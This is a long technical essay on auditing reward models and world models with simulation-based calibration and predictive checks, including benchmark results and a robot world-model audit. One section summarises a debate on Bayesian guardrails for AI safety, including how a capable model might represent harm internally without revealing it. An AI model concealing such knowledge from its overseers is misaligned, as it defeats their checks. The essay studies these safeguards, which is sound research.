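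In simulation-based calibration, the statistician draws many true values from the prior. For each one, the statistician simulates a data set, runs the inference program on it, and takes a number of draws from the posterior that the program returns. The number of these draws that fall below the true value is called the rank. With nine draws, the rank can be any whole number from 0 to 9.

If the program is correct, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the nine posterior draws. It came from the prior and produced the data, so once the data are known, it is distributed like a tenth draw from the posterior.

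A histogram of the ranks from many simulations should therefore be flat, apart from chance variation. Its shape helps to identify the fault:

- If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the draws, and the histogram is high at both ends.
- If they are too wide, the true value usually lands in the middle, and the histogram has a hump.
- If they are shifted towards low values, the true value tends to exceed the draws, and high ranks pile up.

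Spikes at the ends can also mean that successive draws were correlated. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per histogram bar.

A flat histogram doesn't guarantee that the posterior is useful. A program that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass, because its draws and the true value would come from the same distribution. The statistician should also check that the posterior gets narrower as the data grow. The method tests only the computation. It can't reveal what the model leaves out, because the simulated data come from the model itself.

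### Recovering a known reward

The same idea can test reward models, although Talts and colleagues did not design it for them. The auditor invents a reward with a weight of 2 on correctness, 1 on clarity and 0 on length. They then take pairs of real answers rated on all three and replace people's choices between them with choices simulated from this reward. If one answer is a unit more correct but a unit less clear than the other, its reward is one point higher and it wins 73% of the time.

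Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of answers, and the two answers in each pair differ by one unit on every feature, in a random direction. Fitting the three weights to the simulated choices should give 90% intervals of about ±0.19 for correctness and clarity and ±0.15 for length. The auditor simulates new choices many times, refits the model each time and counts how often each interval contains the true weight. With 400 repetitions, coverage between about 87% and 93% is consistent with 90%. If the intervals for length contain the true weight of zero only 60% of the time, an auditor using this method will regularly report a bias towards long or short answers where none exists.

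Testing with a single true value can mislead here too, because a Bayesian 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time on average over the prior, not for each possible value. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 2 is unusual, and with little data a correct program will pull its estimate towards zero and miss more than 10% of the time. The weights 2, 1 and 0 are good for a first trial, but a full test draws new weights from the prior for every repetition and checks the ranks.

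A neural reward model has no parameter labelled "correctness", so the auditor has to test differences between scores. For a pair that differs only by one unit of correctness, the true difference is 2, and the auditor checks whether the ensemble's interval for the difference contains 2. The interval should be computed from the score difference within each member, which also removes any constant that a member adds to all its scores. Hundreds of repetitions are feasible if only a small output layer has to be trained on a frozen language model, but they usually take too much compute for a full-size network.

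Even a perfect result in simulation doesn't show that the model is right about real readers. Suppose real readers like flattery, and flattering answers tend to be longer. The three-feature model, when fitted to their choices, will put a positive weight on length, possibly with a narrow interval. The simulation can't reveal this mistake because the simulated readers' choices don't depend on flattery.

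### The dispute over Bayesian uncertainty and safety

Some researchers want to use a posterior to decide which actions an AI may take, so the posterior's quality matters for safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose AI systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

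In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants AI systems to keep considering many explanations of the data, so that they avoid confidently wrong predictions about harm. The system could refuse an action if even one plausible explanation predicts that it would be catastrophic. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio adds that estimates of the posterior can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power would then improve the safeguard.

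*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a related paper by Bengio and colleagues, proves bounds for rules of this kind, assuming a reliable posterior is available. The person who presented it on an AI safety research forum agreed that obtaining such a posterior is the hard part.

A forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* focused on whether the Bayesian part helps at all. The defender of the Bayesian part pointed out that ordinary training keeps a single hypothesis even when several fit the data. A network trained to tell types of tank apart may instead learn to tell day from night, and an agent trained to collect coins may learn to move right. A learner that properly weighted the alternative hypotheses might avoid such mistakes, or at least expose them when the hypotheses disagree.

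The main critic replied that the outcome depends on the prior. If the prior is the range of networks that normal training could produce, the posterior will contain many networks with the same false pattern, much as an ensemble would. If some other prior is better, developers could build it into ordinary training. The critic also asked why five draws from a posterior should help if five networks in an ensemble do not. A million draws might cover more possibilities, but a system that rejected every action that any draw rated unacceptable would never act.

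The defender replied to this last point that very different hypotheses often agree on what matters. For example, nearly every plausible floor plan for a randomly chosen building includes a door and a roof, even though nobody can guess the exact plan. The defender conceded more on the comparison with ensembles, accepting that a Bayesian learner would in the limit behave much like a large ensemble with the same prior. The Bayesian learner might still need less computation, allow stronger proofs, handle very improbable events better or have a prior that people can read and change. The critic was interested only in the readable prior, and thought an ensemble of interpretable models would provide the same benefit. The defender said these advantages will remain speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to examine.

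*RewardUQ* gives the critic some support, since its Bayesian head did not consistently beat the ensembles. But that head was Bayesian only in its last layer, and the tests used standard benchmark pairs, not the unfamiliar situations at issue. The critic is more convincing on the importance of the prior. Christian and colleagues found biases that could persist after training on 100,000 preference pairs, and a posterior that starts from the same pretrained model has no obvious protection against them.

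The critic's deeper worry was that uncertainty may not be the main problem. A capable world model might represent internally that an action will cause harm without showing this in its output. AI safety researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The critic thought that most of the useful work lies in solving this problem, and that a posterior over models nobody can interpret does not solve it. The defender suggested training a model to directly predict the quantities that define harm, or building an interpretable model by hand with help from language models. The critic answered that a model trained on cases people can label may still fail on cases they cannot.

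They also disagreed about how much the world model must cover. The defender argued that it needs to predict only the quantities the safety specification mentions, just as engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic thought that for ambitious specifications those quantities could depend on almost anything, so the model would need to be about as capable as the AI it checks.

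The defender's best example was chess. Learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well, so a world model of chess could be accurate even where the player makes mistakes. A verifier could then show that, if the learned rules are right, the player cannot lose within a given number of moves. During play, an operator could compare each of the world model's predictions with what happens on the board and stop the player at the first mismatch. This safeguard doesn't require a posterior, but it works only if the world model's errors show up before they matter.

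## Checking a reward model against held-out human choices

An auditor can check a reward model by comparing its predictions with people's choices on pairs held out from training, much as the operator checks the chess model.

### Drawing replicated choices

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward model's scores into a probability for each possible choice, so the auditor can use the model to simulate choices. The auditor keeps the held-out prompts and answers, sets aside people's choices, and draws a new winner for each pair using these probabilities. One pass through all the pairs produces one replicated data set for a predictive check.

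*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes the same check, using parameters drawn from a posterior, for a model of which algorithms outperform others.

### Too few wins for the longer answer

Suppose each of 1,000 held-out pairs contains one clearly longer answer, and the reward model gives that answer a 0.62 probability of being chosen in each pair. The model predicts that people will choose the longer answer 620 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.62 × 0.38), or about 15. If people actually chose it 560 times, that is almost four standard deviations below the prediction. Fewer than one in 10,000 replicated sets simulated from the model would have a count that low.

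Accuracy can't reveal this fault, because it counts a prediction as correct whenever the chosen answer had the higher score. The model is right on 560 pairs. It would still be right on 560 if it gave the longer answer a 0.99 chance, or a 0.56 chance, which would match people's choices much better. The size of the score difference matters when the scores are used to train a policy. A 0.62 chance corresponds to a lead of 0.49 points and a 0.56 chance to a lead of 0.24, so the model gives longer answers about twice the advantage that people's choices justify.

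The calculation assumes that the choices are independent. Suppose that 20 people judged 50 pairs each, and that their tastes for length differ enough that two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The standard deviation then nearly doubles, to about 28.5, so the shortfall is only about two standard deviations. An auditor therefore needs to know who made each choice.

The shortfall may also arise because the reward model's scores are too far apart in general. In that case, the answers it favours will win less often than predicted in every kind of pair. If the auditor finds the same shortfall in pairs of equal length, dividing all the scores by a constant may fix it. Even if the shortfall appears only when the answers differ in length, that doesn't prove that the model rewards length itself, because longer answers may also be more detailed. To isolate the cause, the auditor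 has to edit an answer and score it again.

### Topics and annotators

An overall count can be right because errors in different groups cancel. If a reward model predicts that the longer answer will win 310 of 500 coding questions and 310 of 500 health questions, but people choose it in 72% of the coding questions and 52% of the health questions, the total is 620, as predicted. Yet each group is off by 50 wins, more than four standard deviations. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with predictions of musical taste, which can be correct on average but wrong for every age group. It is therefore worth counting wins separately by topic and by difference in length, and correcting for the number of tests.

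Differences between groups of annotators need a separate check. A standard reward model has no input for who is judging, so it predicts the same win rates for any two groups that judge the same pairs. If the real rates differ by more than chance would explain, the score averages over different preferences. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) uses a similar predictive check to test whether people who ranked different numbers of items had the same preferences.

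Without a record of who made each choice, pairwise choices may not be enough to distinguish groups of annotators with different preferences. If half of all people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, their anonymous choices look like coin flips. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them takes rankings of at least three answers.

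Thies and colleagues give an example of the limits of pairwise checks. All six orders of three items are equally common, but a model gives one order and its reverse a probability of one third each, and the other four orders one twelfth each. Every pairwise probability is still one half, so comparing pairs doesn't reveal the error. With full rankings, the auditor can compare how often each answer takes each place in the real and replicated data, as *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model* (2020) suggests.

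### Near-ties and cycles

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow ties, so if annotators could call one, the auditor has to drop those pairs or extend the formula. With several votes per pair, the auditor can instead use the share of pairs on which people were almost evenly divided. For example, with ten votes per pair, a model that gives one answer a 90% chance in every pair will produce a split of 6–4 or closer in about 1% of pairs, compared with about 66% if it gives each answer a 50% chance.

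In a cycle, people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Single scores can't rank three answers that way, but replicated choices drawn from those scores can form cycles by chance. When all three scores are equal, a quarter of replicated triples are cycles. With one point between neighbouring answers the share is 13%, and with three points it is below half a percent. The auditor therefore compares the number of cycles in the human choices with the number in the replicated sets. This check requires human choices on all three pairs, so it can't be run on a data set with only two answers per prompt.

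Cycles can also appear when the choices of several people are combined, even if each person is consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent these majorities, whatever formula links its scores to choices.

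Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, developed a test for cycles and applied it to language models' choices. Seven models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, such as deciding which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. If a single score with independent noise explains the choices, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' choices broke this rule and compared the result with choices simulated from a single score.

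In nearly every case, the real violations were too large to be due to chance, even with the wording of the question and the order of the options held fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several scores often predicted the choices better than a single score. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture was equivalent to about 2.6 equally common scores. That does not prove that people follow two or three separate rankings, since cycles can also arise when people weigh several features at once. Still, developers could run the same test on human choices before training a reward model on them.

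### Which tests predict the trained policy

Developers check a reward model largely to predict how it will affect a policy trained with it. Training the policy is the direct test, but it is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, looked for cheaper measures that predict the result. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 choices by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. It also contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, with 32 sampled responses to each. The benchmark scores reward models on 12 metrics in 12 domains.

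Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the "chosen" one, and a random draw by rank supplied the "rejected" one. Frick and colleagues trained the copies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reinforcement learning. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model they were judging.

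Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on human choices was the best predictor of the final scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, which supports checking groups separately. The final scores were almost unrelated to how well a reward model reproduced people's overall ranking of 20 language models, and they correlated negatively with scores on the original RewardBench.

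Nine reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. A standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain, so the highest correlation they found is probably an overestimate.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested far more reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The six domains cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. The ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above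 every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection on seven other tests. This is strong evidence that the score can be used to predict best-of-16 performance, though the wide range of quality among the models makes a high correlation easier to reach.

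The results were different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built on a different language model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. So whether a reward model is a good choice can depend on the policy it is used to train.

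Thies and colleagues checked calibration on the same benchmark. They turned the scores of the four answers into probabilities and compared these with how often each answer was correct. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the relation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The benchmark's designers supplied the correct answers, so this check measures how well a model's confidence matches correctness more than how well it matches disagreement among people. It is not yet known whether better calibration leads to better policies.

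### Why some ranking errors do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for accuracy's mixed record. Reinforcement learning generally makes an answer more probable only if its score is above the policy's current average. A reward model may wrongly rank a bad answer above a better one, but if the bad answer still scores below average, the policy will generally not learn to write it. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also matter little.

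Some reward model errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true rewards left it stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the mediocre answer's reward was wrongly set to −1, the policy learned to write the best answer without getting stuck first.

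Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They tried a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors when the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

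Other benchmarks from 2026 also vary in how well they predict results:

- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Two earlier tests of personal preferences reached at most 0.14.
- *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. That difference is too small to mean much.
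- *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted training results only weakly, while a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on one data set.

An auditor can use accuracy to rule out poor reward models, but these results give little basis for choosing among good ones before reinforcement learning. None of the studies tested whether checks on replicated choices would do better.

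### Inferring the objective behind a policy

*The Alignment Auditor*, released in October 2025 and accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, infers which rewards could explain a policy's behaviour. The researchers first trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so that each policy's objective was known. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's text as the preferred answer.

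The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model's internal state. The weights have a normal prior centred on zero, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each preference. The researchers approximated the posterior and updated it in five rounds. Each round used new pairs and took the previous round's posterior as its prior.

The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in 75% of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate helpfulness task, both figures were close to 73%. The posterior also narrowed from round to round.

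The researchers then inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to see whether the posterior would flag the unusual cases. They scored each signal by the probability that it was higher for a random case with the keywords than for a random case without them, where 0.5 is guessing. The variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, its average scored about 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier scored barely above 0.5.

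The last test used the inferred reward to train the original model. A reward inferred from one round of evidence led the model to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words but made no sense. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier itself did. Accuracy did not reveal this difference. In a separate comparison, single-round inference was right on 76.0% of pairs and five-round inference on 75.2%.

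This policy test is the best evidence for the method. The narrowing posterior is weaker evidence, because such a posterior usually narrows as data accumulate, even if no weighted sum of the features matches the true objective. The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which tends to make the posterior too narrow. The paper reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and an answer's distance from the training data, but much of this correlation follows from the formula for a linear model, in which larger feature values give a larger variance.

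The paper's Brier score of 0.053 for Llama-3.2-1B also can't come from the same predictions as the model's reported accuracy, at least under the usual definition of the score as the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Each wrong prediction adds at least 0.25 before averaging, so a model that is wrong on a quarter of pairs can't score below about 0.06.

The researchers acknowledge that a linear reward may be too simple for complex behaviour, that the result depends on the chosen features, and that they used a classifier in place of human judgement. They also had copies of each model from before and after training. An outside auditor with access only to the finished model would need another source of contrasting answers.

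## Checking a world model against recorded trajectories

A recording of a robot contains both the actions it took and what happened next, so an auditor can use it to test a world model, much as they would use held-out choices to test a reward model.

### Replaying a recording

The auditor picks a moment in a held-out recording, gives the world model the true state at that moment, and supplies the recorded actions one by one. The model gets no more true states after the start, so its predictions form a rollout. If those predictions involve chance, the auditor repeats the run many times. In the predictive check, the rollouts are the replicated data and the recorded trajectory is the real data.

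The auditor first compares the world model's average error at each horizon with that of a baseline, such as the forecast that nothing will change, because an error of 0.4 means little by itself. A world model that does worse than the baseline at some horizon has no skill at that horizon.

The second check is coverage. The auditor takes an interval that should contain a known share of outcomes and counts how often the recorded value falls inside it. For a normal distribution, 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. Each horizon needs a separate count, because an interval can be about right one step ahead and far too narrow 100 steps ahead.

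Neither comparison assesses the path as a whole. In the recording of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, a stride takes 27 time steps of 0.02 seconds each. Suppose a world model's strides take 28. After 368 time steps, its legs are almost half a stride out of phase with the recording, and the error in its joint angles is large, even though the model walks almost like the robot. A model whose legs drift to their average position and stop can score better. For a regular swing, a frozen leg has half the average squared error of a leg that swings correctly but with random timing. Counting strides distinguishes the frozen model from the real robot, which takes 13 or 14 strides in that time. Distance travelled and the share of time with two feet on the ground also describe the path as a whole.

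### Ten episodes of trotting

Singh published the audit of ANYmal's world model in November 2026. It measures error and coverage by horizon on rollouts of recorded commands, although it was not designed as a Bayesian check. The public release of the Robotic World Model included code, one trained model and one 200-second recording of simulated trotting, in which the robot never falls. Each of the recording's 10,000 rows holds 45 body measurements and 12 joint commands. The file does not mark where episodes begin or end, but at ten points every joint speed and command is exactly zero. Singh inferred from these resets that the recording contains ten episodes of 20 seconds.

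Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. Singh also found that the released evaluation code supplied each joint command one step late, which raised the released model's one-step error by 55%. Because misaligned actions can make a good model look bad, it is worth checking their timing first when replaying recorded actions.

The audit measured prediction error in three main pools of world models:

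| Pool | World models | Independent held-out trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Main pool | 97 | 4 |
| Five splits, with each episode held out once | 255 | 20 |
| Other network designs | 38 | 4 |

Most of the 255 are compressed copies of other models. The small numbers in the last column matter more than the large ones beside them. The network needs 32 steps of history, and the longest test runs for 368 more, so each episode has room for only two trajectories that don't overlap. An earlier version of the analysis used 3,200 overlapping trajectories, which came from four independent ones. With only four, one method winning every comparison is weak evidence that it is better, because if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all four one time in eight.

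Singh also registered decision rules by saving a dated copy of each one before running the measurements that test it. Each rule set a threshold and allowed the verdict "not settled". The timestamps come from Singh's own repositories, so they are weaker evidence than an outside registry's. One of the first rules compared two training methods eight steps ahead, and the expected winner passed. But that result relied on overlapping trajectories. On independent ones, the verdict under the same rule was "not settled" in all eight variants, so Singh withdrew the claim and registered a new rule for 368 steps, the length of the released test.

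### The order reverses with the horizon

Rollout training makes the network predict eight steps ahead from its own predictions. Teacher forcing gives it the true previous state at every step, so it learns to predict only one step ahead.

At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, rollout training had the lower error on all ten held-out episodes, on average by a factor of 5.9. One step ahead, teacher forcing did slightly better overall, though on only six of the ten episodes. A second measure of error shows the change along the way, and so does an experiment in which Singh deleted the smallest 30% of a network's weights:

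| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, divided by error with rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill left after deleting 30% of the weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

Skill here measures how much better the model predicts than a forecast of no change, so a negative figure means the damaged model does worse than that forecast. In a one-step test, the wrong training method would have scored better, and a model that was useless at 368 steps would have passed.

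Teacher forcing fails at long range because the network never learns to correct its own errors. To measure this, Singh started pairs of rollouts from almost identical internal states and tracked the gap between them. In models trained to predict one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, which multiplies a small error by about 3.4 over two seconds. In models trained on eight-step rollouts, it shrank at 0.43 per second, to about 0.42 of its original size over the same period. This explanation does not fit the released model, which amplifies small errors but still predicts accurately. That model was trained on far more data, possibly including these episodes.

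Both models did worse than a stronger baseline, which assumes that the robot keeps its last measured velocity. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the baseline's position error was 0.45 metres, compared with 0.51 metres for the rollout-trained model and 0.84 metres for the teacher-forced model.

Across the 57 trained models in the main pool, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps (rank correlation −0.50). Eight-step error had a correlation of +0.84 with error at 100 steps across all 97 models in the pool. A check of the path's consistency reached +0.95 without using recorded outcomes, by testing whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. But a consistent rollout can still be wrong, and when Singh used a similar consistency score to flag individual bad steps, it performed no better than chance.

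### An uncertainty with the right order and the wrong size

The released model is a small ensemble, with five output heads on one shared network. A follow-up method by the same developers measures uncertainty by the disagreement between the heads and subtracts it from the reward, to keep the policy away from situations where the model's predictions are uncertain.

At 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but an interval of one standard deviation covered only 4.6% of outcomes instead of the expected 68%. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. The released model may have been trained on the episodes used in this check, so its coverage on new data could be worse.

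The 0.90 correlation is also easier to achieve than it looks, because error and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout. The step number is trivial to compute and would also tend to correlate with error. When Singh compared errors within the same rollout and at similar depth, the correlation fell to 0.42, which is much weaker but still useful.

The intervals are narrow partly because the heads share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences can't build up during the rollout. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

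A separate multiplier for each horizon brought coverage to within ten percentage points of 68%, but it did not correct the tails. At 100 steps, an interval of two standard deviations still covered only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. If the disagreement were too small by a constant factor, the developer could compensate with a heavier penalty during training, but no single penalty can correct a factor that rises from 6.6 to 31 within one imagined run.

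### Inventory, one week at a time and in one run

A business simulator behaved differently over a long run. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon researchers' simulator of inventory at a major retailer. The simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, which the retailer's orders should hardly affect, and predicts how orders, deliveries and stock respond to an ordering policy.

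The researchers compared the simulator's output with a year-long real deployment covering about 20,000 products. In the one-step version, they reset the simulator to the true state every week, while in the continuous version they started it once and let it run. They then plotted the real value against the simulated value for each product and week, and fitted a line through the origin. A slope of 1 means the simulated amounts have the right scale, and R² measures how closely the individual values match.

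| Quantity | Slope, one-step | Slope, continuous | R², one-step | R², continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Deliveries | 0.67 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Stock | 0.90–0.91 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

For deliveries, the slope hardly changed while R² fell by three quarters, so an auditor who looked only at the slope would have missed the change. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to random variation that accumulates over the run, and find that averaging several rollouts reduces this variation. The fall doesn't prove that the simulator is bad at long range, because the real delivery weeks would also differ if the year could be run twice. The fair test is whether the real deliveries fall within the spread of many continuous rollouts, but the paper does not report this test.

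Total weekly deliveries were wrong by only about 13% in the one-step version, so the simulator can't have overstated all deliveries by the roughly 50% that a slope of 0.67 would imply if taken literally. The slope may be low partly because the simulated values vary randomly, which pulls this kind of slope below 1 even when the simulator is perfect.

The simulator matched reality better for products that the new ordering policy had controlled than for products still under the old one. Some of that gap is expected, because for the second group the simulation and the real data involve different policies. Despite the simulator's errors, a forecasting network trained on its rollouts predicted real deliveries under the new policy better than the same network trained on older real data. The improvement was 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in this deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 in a second one. Both deployments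 used the same simulator, so the result may not carry over to other businesses.

### Video models that rank robot policies

Some world models predict camera images, and per-pixel error is a poor measure of whether a robot picked up a cup. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for better statistics. They took 324,000 short rollout segments from world models submitted to a public challenge and chained them into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. People then scored the episodes, mainly by whether the task ended as it had on the real robot.

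The consistency of the main objects' appearance correlated with these scores at 0.88, while the stability of the background correlated at −0.45. Ma and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to motionless videos, which have a perfectly stable background but show no response to any action. However, the metric they describe already penalizes lack of motion. Singh had a similar problem with policies. In an early test, policies that stood still ranked third and fourth of nine because they never fell.

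A more direct check is to run several policies in the video model and see whether they succeed as often as they do in reality. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team did this with the video generator Veo in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. It also ran more than 1,600 real trials. Each simulated run started from real camera images and lasted eight seconds. Unlike in a replayed recording, the policy chose its actions from the generated images, so an error in the video could lead it to act differently. People judged whether each run succeeded.

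The video model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, which is the largest real difference in success rate between a policy and any other that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time, and the model predicts 60%, 30% and 35%. The model swaps the last two, which really differ by five points, so the result is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 3.3 points. The ordinary correlation is 0.96 even though every prediction is 10 to 20 points too low, so a developer couldn't judge from either number whether a policy is good enough to use.

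The team also changed backgrounds and objects in the starting images and rebuilt the changed scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the predicted effects of the different types of change had a correlation of 0.86 with the real effects. The generated videos sometimes contained objects that appeared from nowhere, and contact with small objects remained difficult.

Later studies report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, using 100 hours on a single high-end chip. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.99, but against a physics simulator. These correlations are less precise than they look because each policy is only one data point. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six video models, each tested on the same five policies against a physics simulator. With five points, a standard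 95% interval around BWM's own 0.978 runs from about 0.70 to 0.999, so the table can't reliably rank the best models.

Other studies replay recorded actions instead of letting the policy respond to the video. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) did so for six policies in 90 matched sessions and found a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates. *OSCAR* (2026) used the same design with seven policies. Replaying actions is an easier test than it seems, because the actions contain clues to the outcome. For example, a robot may reach for a block again if it has dropped it, but moves on to the bowl if it still holds the block.

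Some video models rank policies in the wrong order. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), one model gave an early version of a policy a higher success rate than the fully trained version. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some models reversed the real order of two policies when they generated each image in only two refinement steps. Developers prefer few steps for speed, so an auditor should test the model with the settings developers will use in practice.

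World models can underestimate or overestimate success rates. The Veo model underestimated them, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) overestimated them in a small test with five real runs per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) traced this kind of overestimate to failed grasps that the video showed as successes. In its comparison models, the fitted line gave a policy that never succeeds a predicted success rate of almost 9% but gave a perfect policy about the right score, so weak policies were overrated most. Extra training on changed actions cut the average error, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

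The results of these comparisons also depend on which policies they include. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video. A policy trained inside the world model is especially likely to do both.

### From prediction error to a policy that walks

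Singh tested this situation with the 18 fine-tuned copies of ANYmal's world model, 13 of which produced failing policies. Singh trained each copy for between 5 and 320 steps on data from a physics simulation of the robot, then trained two or three policies inside it. Each policy received a walking score based on how closely its speed and turning matched its instructions. The developers' policy scored 0.942, and standing still scored 0.069. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

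Very little fine-tuning was enough to make a copy fail. At the original learning rate, three of the four copies fine-tuned for 5 steps still produced walking policies, but all eight fine-tuned for 20 or 80 steps failed. Every copy predicted better than the original at short range, but only two did so 100 steps ahead, and only two at 368. A check at 100 steps would have raised doubts about most of the copies, including at least three of the five that still produced walking policies.

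The three of these 19 models with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error. The three with the lowest error at 368 steps all produced walking policies. But across all 19 models, the rank correlation between 100-step accuracy and walking was only 0.16 (interval −0.34 to 0.65), and the registered verdict was "not settled".

In another experiment, accuracy at 100 steps also failed to identify a good model. Singh trained a new world model from scratch on six million steps of physics data, and it was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' policy fell in 39% of the episodes imagined by the new model and in none of those imagined by the released model. At 368 steps, the new model's error was more than twice the released model's. Singh later found that the new model had been trained too little and with poorly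 scaled data, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-built model would behave.

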